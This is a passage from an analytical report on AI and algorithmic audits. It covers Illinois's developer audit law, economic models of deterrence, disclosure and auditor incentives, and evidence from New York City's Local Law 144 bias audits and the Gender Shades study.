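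The auditor must be independent and experienced, with no financial interest in the developer. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The two sides could easily disagree about which materials are necessary. For example, a developer might offer its written test results when the auditor wants to query the model.

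The Act also requires the developer to retain audit results and, within 30 days, publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The report also goes to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

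It isn't clear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. Developers and would-be auditors have until 2028 to create one.

### Does this reward vague promises?

Critics of audits like Illinois's can object that a firm judged by its own promises will promise as little as possible. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to postponing a release if the model gives dangerous answers in more than 5% of a specified set of biology tests. A rival commits only to "appropriate safeguards" against "unacceptable" risks. Both then release models that give dangerous answers in 7% of those tests. The auditor has to report that the first developer broke its promise but would struggle to show that the rival did. The first developer's lawyers will probably want to remove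 the 5% limit from next year's framework.

The DSA audits support this objection. Auditors often found breaches of the specific duty to notify people but seldom found breaches of the open-ended duty to reduce risks. EY also accepted Facebook's own definition of "frequently".

One reply is that the law lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a developer cannot leave one out, and requires the developer to publish the framework, so it cannot keep a weak promise secret. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare rival developers' frameworks and ask why one lacks a limit that another sets. Specific promises also let an auditor check things that legislators don't yet know how to define. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Illinois law moves regulation from requiring companies to document their risk management towards requiring them to show that it operates as intended.

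Publication helps only if readers notice the vagueness and somebody acts on it, though. A clean audit report may hide the vagueness, because "complied with its framework" sounds equally good for both developers.

Auditors can set their own tests for vague wording. The DSA requires terms and conditions in "clear, plain" language, which is no more precise than "appropriate safeguards". Holznagel points out that when FTI audited X, it applied specific readability tests and disclosed its benchmark. An auditor in Illinois could do the same by stating what it takes "appropriate" to mean and testing the developer against that. Where no reasonable test exists, the auditor could report that it cannot verify the promise, instead of counting it as kept. The rival's published report would then list its unverifiable promises, while the careful developer's would show one broken promise and how far it missed.

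## When would an audit change what a self-interested firm does?

Economists usually assume that a firm deciding whether to keep a promise cares only about profit. Under that assumption, a developer whose audit report shows a broken promise will keep the next one only if the report cost it more than it saved by breaking the last one. This assumption is too harsh for most firms, but it fits the minority that Williamson thought safeguards were needed against.

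### Deterrence

Suppose a vendor of hiring software could earn an extra $200,000 by falsely claiming that its tool is fair. (The dollar figures and percentages for vendors and auditors in these examples are made up.) There is a 10% chance that an auditor will examine the tool, and a 50% chance that the examination will expose the claim. The vendor therefore has a 5% chance of getting caught, and lying pays unless getting caught costs more than $4 million. In general, a false claim is unprofitable if:

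chance of audit × chance of detection × loss if caught > gain

The loss includes fines, customers who leave and any of the $200,000 gain that the vendor forfeits. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) counts the forfeited gain separately from the penalty. Counted that way, a vendor that forfeits the whole $200,000 needs to face a further penalty of $3.8 million.

The condition gives a rough idea of what the Illinois law can achieve. The law requires yearly audits, so the chance of an audit is 100%. If auditors detected half of all broken commitments and the attorney general always imposed the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, the fine would deter only breaches that gained the developer less than $500,000. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue could easily save more than that by skipping safety work, so most of the deterrence would have to come from lost customers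 and a damaged reputation.

The gain from lying also depends on how much it would cost to make the claim true. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model people, such as loan applicants, who can either fake a qualification or earn it. When they can afford to earn it, faking it gains them only what they save by not earning it. If the vendor could make its tool fair for $50,000, lying would save it $50,000, and a loss of just over $1 million would deter the lie. If the vendor can't afford to make the tool fair, an audit can stop the lie without improving the tool, because the vendor will drop the claim and keep selling the tool.

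The model also implies that a firm with several ways to cheat is deterred only when all of them are unprofitable, so a vendor whose audit covers race and sex can still make false claims about disabled applicants. It further implies that when every firm faces the same chance of an audit, those with the most to lose stop cheating first. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the $200,000 lie is unprofitable on average for a company with $6 million of business at stake, but profitable for a start-up whose owners can lose at most $1 million.

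A 50% chance of losing $400,000 deters the vendor as much as a 5% chance of losing $4 million, but the larger penalty can do more harm to honest vendors, because auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly accuse honest vendors a tenth as often as they catch dishonest ones, an honest vendor loses $20,000 on average either way, but a single wrongful loss of $4 million could close a small company. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that does not bear the harm to wrongly accused vendors prefers severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. They also find that checking should stop at the level that just deters cheating, because further checking only produces false accusations.

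### What a pass tells a buyer

An audit can also change a firm's conduct by giving buyers a reason to pay more for a system that passes. How much more they have reason to pay depends on how often unfair systems also pass. Suppose half of all systems are fair and two auditors each pass 95% of the fair ones, but the lenient auditor passes 60% of the unfair ones and the strict auditor passes 10%. Out of 200 systems, the lenient auditor would pass 95 fair and 60 unfair ones, so a system that passed would have about a 61% chance of being fair. With the strict auditor, which would pass 95 fair and 10 unfair ones, the chance would be about 90%.

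| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system is fair before the audit | 50% | 50% |
| Chance after a pass | 61% | 90% |
| Chance after a fail | 11% | 5% |

A fail from either auditor is strong evidence that a system is unfair, but only the strict auditor's pass is strong evidence that it is fair. Even that pass leaves a buyer much less certain when few systems are fair. If only one in ten is, the pass raises the buyer's confidence that the system is fair from 10% to 51%.

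The strict auditor also gives vendors a stronger reason to repair their systems. Suppose a pass brings in $300,000 of extra profit and a repair costs $200,000. With the lenient auditor, repairing an unfair system raises its chance of passing from 60% to 95%, which is worth $105,000, so the vendor doesn't repair it. With the strict auditor, the chance rises from 10% to 95%, which is worth $255,000, so the vendor pays for the repair.

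This works only if buyers know which auditor is strict. If they pay the same for a system whichever auditor certified it, a vendor with an unfair system will hire the lenient one. Buyers also need to know about failed attempts. If auditors make mistakes independently, a vendor that can try three strict auditors and publish any pass has a 27% chance of getting an unfair system certified. A published pass would raise a buyer's confidence that the system is fair from 50% to only about 79%.

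### Does silence give a bad result away?

In theory, buyers could work out the failures from what firms leave unpublished. Suppose five vendors have audited impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and buyers know that every vendor has a result. If none of them publishes, buyers expect the average, 0.75, from each, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 0.65 from the other three, so the vendor with 0.75 publishes. That lowers the expectation to 0.60, so the vendor with 0.65 publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the last vendor has a low ratio because it hasn't published.

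The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument, called unravelling, in 1981. It relies on results that a firm can withhold but cannot fake, which a credible auditor provides. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows one furnace with a low lifetime cost. A wary customer will wonder what the salesman left off the chart.

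Unravelling can fail when outsiders do not know whether a firm has an audit result at all, so governments may need to make firms publish their audits. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to help explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business itself.

Suppose there are many vendors, spread evenly over the same five impact ratios, but only half have had an audit and buyers cannot tell which. A silent vendor may then have no result to publish. Buyers expect a ratio of about 0.71 from a silent vendor, so vendors with audited ratios of 0.65 and 0.55 do better by staying silent. If 90% of vendors have had an audit, buyers expect only about 0.62, so audited vendors with 0.65 publish and only those with 0.55 stay silent. Similarly, an applicant who finds no bias audit on a New York employer's website cannot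 tell whether the employer is hiding a bad result or does not use a tool that the law covers.

In a related model, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. A public register of which systems have been audited could therefore lead firms to disclose bad results, even if the register did not contain the results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling breaks down when buyers are unsure what the seller knows.

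Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough of firms that disclose nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a prediction model once every several years gets little such feedback.

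A firm may also keep quiet because publishing would help its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory with verified evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but a rival may also infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

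In Ding's model, paying laboratories to report can make a rival speed up more often. Suppose the payment doubles a laboratory's total benefit from warning, which also includes the lower risk of an accident. As long as the rival speeds up after only some of the warnings, the laboratory issues twice as many and each is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. A laboratory whose only reason to report is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too will issue a warning only if doing so reduces the expected risk. An outside reward can make it profitable to issue a warning that does more harm than good.

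### When the auditor decides how hard to look

The deterrence condition assumes a fixed chance of detection, but that chance depends on how hard the auditor looks, and the auditor has its own interests. Looking hard takes time and money, which are wasted if the firm is honest. In the inspection game, a firm that cheats gains *g* but loses *F* if the auditor looks hard. The auditor spends *k* to look hard and earns *r* for catching a cheat.

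| | Auditor looks hard | Auditor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cheats | Firm gets *g* − *F*, auditor gets *r* − *k* | Firm gets *g*, auditor gets 0 |
| Firm is honest | Firm gets 0, auditor gets −*k* | Both get 0 |

When *F* is larger than *g* and *r* is larger than *k*, the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, is one in which both act unpredictably. If the auditor always looked hard, the firm would never cheat, so the auditor would have no reason to look. But if the auditor stopped looking altogether, the firm would always cheat, and looking would be worthwhile again.

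Let *y* be the probability that the auditor looks hard and *x* the probability that the firm cheats. The firm is willing to mix cheating with honesty only if both pay the same, and the auditor is willing to mix looking with not looking only on the same terms:

*g* − *yF* = 0, so *y* = *g*/*F*

*xr* − *k* = 0, so *x* = *k*/*r*

The penalty *F* does not appear in the formula for cheating. Suppose *g* is $200,000, *F* is $1 million, *k* is $50,000 and *r* is $250,000.

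| | Auditor looks hard | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty doubles to $2 million | 10% | 20% |
| Reward for a catch doubles to $500,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Cost of looking hard halves to $25,000 | 20% | 10% |

A larger penalty discourages cheating at first. The auditor then finds less cheating, so it checks less often, until cheating returns to 20%. A larger reward for the auditor makes checking worthwhile even when cheating is rare. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the political scientist George Tsebelis with using the game to expose the common mistake of treating the chance of getting caught as fixed when the inspector is also reacting.

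Better access reduces cheating, as a larger reward does. If looking hard exposes only half of all false claims, the formulas become *y* = *g*/(0.5*F*) and *x* = *k*/(0.5*r*). With the starting figures, the auditor looks hard 40% of the time and the firm cheats 40% of the time. If a vendor restricts access, cheating can therefore become more common even though the auditor looks hard more often.

The result about penalties depends on several assumptions. The auditor must care only about its own costs and rewards, and its reward must not depend on the penalty. If the auditor received a quarter of every fine, doubling the fine would double the reward and halve the cheating. The penalty must also exceed the gain from cheating, since otherwise the firm would cheat even if it were sure of getting caught. Finally, the auditor must be unable to commit in advance to how often it checks.

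Ishikawa and Fontanari drop another assumption, that both sides calculate their best strategies perfectly. They simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. Very large penalties nearly always eliminated cheating, and so did penalties only just above the gain from cheating, while medium-sized ones did worst. In the simulation, large penalties slow the inspectors' reactions, so cheating can die out before the inspectors stop inspecting, and it can never return because there is nobody left to copy. This is weak support for large penalties in AI auditing, because a real vendor can think of cheating without an example to follow.

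### Fixing the audit rate in advance

Penalties work much better if the auditor can commit to an audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that announces how often it will check claims, for example from people applying for benefits or loans. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant who lies gains 1 but loses 4 if audited. Everyone lies when the chance of an audit is below one in four, and nobody does when it is above.

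If 100 hiring vendors each gain $200,000 by cheating and lose $1 million if caught, cheating loses them money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. An auditor who commits to thoroughly examining 21 vendors chosen at random deters all 100. If the penalty doubles, 11 examinations are enough. Das and colleagues prove that if an agency commits to an audit policy, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never makes it worse off, because it can check less often and still deter the same people.

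The threshold also makes a slightly underfunded programme almost useless. If deterrence takes 20 examinations and the auditor can afford only 19, all 100 vendors may cheat. Real vendors differ in what they gain and lose by cheating, so deterrence would fall more gradually, but a programme with half the necessary budget could still prevent much less than half the cheating.

An audit's effect also depends on whether the firm expects another. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with a limited number of visits and a firm that knows how many remain. If the inspector can commit to its strategy, the firm obeys the law for as long as visits remain. A vendor that knows its only audit of the year is over therefore has no reason to stay careful until the next one, unless that audit will review the whole year.

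A law can require yearly audits, as New York's and Illinois's do, but it is harder to make auditors check carefully. An auditor who skims the documents may write a similar report to one who recalculates every impact ratio. Deterrence makes the problem worse, because when most firms are honest, careful checking finds little and auditors have less reason to do it.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

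In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government should pay AI auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad ones. In their main example, a good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies but has to spend 1 unit on better tools and staff, while a bad auditor spends nothing extra and detects none. AI companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

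The government could pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova and colleagues call an "Adversarial Incentive". Its effect on safety doesn't last, though it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. Once an auditor invests in good tools, companies that adapt to the auditor behave safely, so the auditor has no one to catch and loses its investment. It then gives up, and the companies become unsafe again.

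The alternative is a "Vigilant Incentive", in which the government pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. When companies adapt to the auditor's quality, the auditor's profit is:

| | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, the bounty had almost no effect on safety, while vigilant payments led many auditors to invest and made unsafe behaviour less common. Some unsafe behaviour remained because good auditors sometimes became complacent. Mixing the two schemes worked badly, and making bounties a fifth of the total was enough to destabilise the system.

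This seems to contradict the inspection game, in which a larger reward for catches reduces cheating. The results differ because the firm in the inspection game does not know whether the auditor is looking, so some firms go on cheating and a vigilant auditor sometimes earns the reward. In Bova and colleagues' model, the firm sees the auditor's quality first and cheats only when it is safe. A company can usually find out about an auditor's staff and methods, but not how carefully the auditor will read a particular file. Bounties may therefore encourage effort on individual audits but fail to pay for specialist staff and tools.

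With vigilant payments, the government needs another way to find the unsafe companies that auditors missed, such as monitoring AI incidents, or it will never withdraw a payment. If companies stay unsafe regardless, even a good auditor loses money at 1.2 units, because it misses some of them and forfeits the payment. The scheme worked less well with only ten AI companies, which is closer to the number building the most capable models. Where the risks were low, it could also slow development that society would have preferred to continue.

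Bova and colleagues warn that reputation can act like a bounty for exposing unsafe companies. If buyers trust auditors who expose many of them, an auditor whose clients have all become careful will look unimpressive and may be tempted to exaggerate minor faults.

Another design makes auditors put their own money at risk. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that several auditors vote on whether add-on skills for AI systems are malicious. Auditors whose votes match the consensus earn a reward, and those who vote wrongly lose part of a deposit. Honest voting is the only stable strategy in the paper's model, but the model assumes that any bribe is smaller than the reward, and a large developer could afford a larger bribe. Rewarding agreement also gives auditors little reason to report a fault they expect the others to miss.

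### What the models predict

If these models are right, changes to the rules should have different effects:

| Change | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Larger penalties, auditor free to choose its effort | Less thorough audits and about as much cheating |
| Larger penalties, fixed rate of thorough audits | Less cheating, especially by firms with much to lose |
| Auditors lose their fee when they miss a fault | More thorough audits and less cheating |
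| Public register of who has had an audit | More published bad results |
| Audit covers one kind of claim | Improvement on that claim, with little change elsewhere |

A high pass rate on its own is hard to interpret. If 95% of audited systems pass, vendors may have fixed their systems for fear of failing, the auditors may be lenient, or vendors with bad systems may have avoided the audit or hidden the result. To distinguish these explanations, someone other than the original auditor has to test similar audited and unaudited systems. If audits discipline firms rather than just shield them from criticism, the audited systems should do better, even after adjusting for careful firms being more willing to be audited.

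The best evidence would come from changing the rules for some randomly chosen firms or auditors but not others, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

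## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers have to publish an audit but don't have to pass it, and the results so far show how they respond to that requirement.

### What the law requires

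Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase the Council did not define. DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, later defined it narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

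This definition can have odd results. The law would apply to an employer that gives a résumé-scoring tool 24% of the weight in its decisions and four other criteria 19% each, because the tool counts for more than any other criterion. It would not apply to an employer that gives the same tool 49% and an interview 51%, even though the tool has about twice as much weight there.

A computer must also have helped to choose the tool's inputs and their weights. As Groves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*, the law therefore does not cover formulas whose weights people set by hand, even if they did so to discriminate. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's guide for employers, adds that the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

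An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit less than a year old. It must post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, and each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to provide one.

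The employer is responsible for having an audit done, though a vendor may commission one that its customers can share. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost nearly $550,000. Missing notices count as further violations.

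An employer can publish a very poor audit result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. This would be true even of the results in the sample audit in DCWP's rule, where an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Other laws still ban discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

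The law relies on publicity instead. In theory, applicants will avoid employers that use biased tools, and employers and vendors will improve the tools to protect their reputations.

### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers' compliance about five months after enforcement began. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice for applicants.

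These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tools are covered, and it does not have to tell anyone what it decided. If all 391 employers used covered tools, about 5% complied with the duty to publish an audit. If only 20 did, 90% complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no evidence of compliance but cannot establish a violation either. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice, which have different legal consequences:

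| What the employer may have done | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| Not used any covered tool | No |
| Used a covered tool without knowing about the law | Yes |
| Decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| Accepted that the law applies but not yet found an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| Had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
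| Sent notices to applicants by post or email | No, but it must still post the audit |
| Posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

A later search by Gerchick and colleagues similarly found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Again, the gap does not measure lawbreaking, because some of that software only stores applications or schedules interviews.

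### What the published audits contained

DCWP has no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent 18 months searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits by 11 known auditors, with each audit covering one tool for one type of job. Two of the researchers work for the ACLU, which filed the complaint against Aon, but the team published its data and code so others can check the counts.

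In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. DCWP's sample audits have 23 each, covering sex, race and combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

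Neither figure shows how many of the tools discriminate. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

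High ratios are uncertain too, because 83% of the audits lacked some applicants' race or sex. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues gave a lower estimate of 28% and a higher estimate of 70% for the share of ratios that could really be below 0.8. The lower estimate assumes that applicants with missing data have the same mix of groups as the rest, which they considered unlikely based on research into how employers collect demographic data. They accept that the assumption behind the higher estimate is unlikely too.

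Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, and lets the auditor decide what counts as significant. At least one audit used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the impact ratios will be close to 1.00 in a large sample however biased the tool is. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

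DCWP's guide also allows employers to use test data when they have too little information because they don't ask applicants for their race and sex. An employer can therefore stop asking, avoid finding out how its tool treats different groups, and still have a valid audit.

Most reports (75%) used records of real applicants, though not necessarily those of the employer that posted the report. An employer can use an audit based on many companies' records if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools appeared to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

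Some firms presented their audits as broad approval. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the size of each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. The audit-washing hypothesis predicts this, though some failed audits may not have been published.

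### What the auditors said

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. They concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition enough to allow this. Some of the researchers had commented on DCWP's draft rules as members of civil-society groups, so they were not neutral in that dispute. But their account is consistent with the final rule, under which two employers using the same tool can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit.

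Auditors also had great difficulty getting data. The law regulates the employer, but the vendor usually holds the model and often the records, so an auditor may need cooperation from a company that the law does not cover. Some auditors worried that the vague rules would let dishonest firms choose data that made their tools look fair, or comply in name only.

The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues found that auditors played four roles, offering different services in each. The law gives auditors only the task of producing the report. Auditors who wanted to reduce bias had to do so through other work for the client, such as advising on the model's design or on how the company oversees it.

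These interviews are better evidence about auditors' working conditions than about how common each problem was. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. The interviews also ended only six months after enforcement began.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks the work of state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

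DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations the staff found concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the most frequent auditors under the law, so stricter enforcement could bring their firm more work and more scrutiny.

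The 17 possible violations are unproven, and one company may have had several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The sample came from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled, so it left out every employer that had published nothing. DCWP missed possible faults even in these public documents. It had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

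DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of them (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to acquire it.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. Applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that an employer used a covered tool, and they may not know if the employer also failed to give the required notice. Those who did try to complain may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

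Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively but had rarely done so. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law lets the city go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, stronger reviews of published audits and more technical help. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

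### Why so many employers stayed silent

The law's narrow scope probably explains much of why employers published so few audits. Auditors reported that most companies considered themselves exempt, and an employer can often become exempt by giving a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the tool's score. Such an employer may be complying fully with the law while its applicants still face much the same software as before.

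Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to publish if they were unsure. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and the Comptroller later described such actions as rare. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 (a made-up figure) and an employer would pay the maximum of $547,500 if DCWP caught it using an unaudited tool for a year. Skipping the audit saves money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 3.7%.

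Legal risk raises that threshold. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues point out that such cases can cost far more than the city's fines. The law does not protect employers from other discrimination claims if they publish. If publishing added $100,000 to the same employer's expected legal costs, complying would save it money only when the chance of getting caught exceeded 22%.

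Part of this risk changed in September 2025, when the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its offices to close investigations based on unequal results alone. If fear of that agency was the main reason employers didn't publish audits, more of them should have published after that date. Both searches ended too early to show whether this happened. The effect may be small, because employers still face private lawsuits and the city's own discrimination law.

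Strategic withholding is harder to assess. Outsiders do not know which employers have had an audit, so they cannot infer a bad result from an employer's silence, as disclosure theory predicts. Wright and colleagues list hidden audits as a possibility, but counts of public documents cannot show how many exist. More than half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish imperfect results, though employers may still have withheld much worse ones.

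The law requires a new audit every year while an employer uses a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 firms may have stopped using the tool, decided that it was not covered, ignored the deadline or hidden a worse result, or the researchers may have missed the new report. Someone could use the team's data to check whether those 12 reports had lower ratios than the other 13. Lower ratios would make it more likely that firms hid worse results, but they could also mean that firms dropped tools that performed badly, which would be a success for the law.

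These explanations can also work together. An employer that receives a bad audit can reduce the tool's weight in its decisions, declare the tool exempt and publish nothing. Stronger enforcement alone would lead some employers to change their paperwork instead of their tools. A public register of all hiring software, including tools that employers consider exempt, would make this easier to detect.

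### What changed in 2026

Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, replaced Mayuga as DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained funding, staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Law firms profit from such warnings, but the larger budget does address one of DCWP's main excuses. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

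The priorities WilmerHale describes include algorithmic decisions, personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The department will have to divide its attention between Local Law 144 and these other priorities. In August 2026 its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, linked to an online complaint form but had no collection of published audits. It still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

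New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires the city's technology department to study how algorithms affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them. The study does not cover private employers and will not settle whether bias audits work. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

### Did hiring become fairer?

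Neither the researchers nor the Comptroller compared hiring outcomes under the law with those of a control group, so their work does not show whether Local Law 144 made hiring more or less fair. Wright and colleagues argue that null compliance prevents researchers from finding out, because they cannot tell which employers use covered tools or whether those that publish audits are typical.

The 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024 do not reliably show whether a year of public audits made the tools fairer, even though each pair covers the same tool. Reports often lacked a version number or any other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they could not detect later improvements. Where the data were new, a higher ratio could mean a fairer tool, different applicants or a different mix of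 jobs.

A better test would compare similar jobs inside and outside New York, before and after employers there had to publish audits. Researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and measure whether the gap in responses shrank more in New York. To test Local Law 144, they would need response data from before July 2023. The comparison could also miss a benefit, because a vendor that improved its tool for New York would probably sell the same version everywhere, so hiring would improve outside the city too.

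## Do firms improve their systems after outsiders find faults?

New York's law produced no reliable before-and-after measurements. Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders found a fault in a named company's system and someone later checked what the company did about it.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the best-known of these audits, Gender Shades, in February 2018. They tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people in photographs as men or women. Their test photographs showed members of parliament, of whom 46.4% had darker skin and 44.6% were women. In some widely used photo collections, only about 5% of the people had darker skin, so a developer testing on them could easily overlook errors on darker-skinned women.

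The researchers had the same access to the software as any paying customer. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper with the company names removed, and two months later they published the names. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not named. At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The error rate for the same group was 31.37% at Amazon and 22.50% at Kairos. The gap in this table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

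| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
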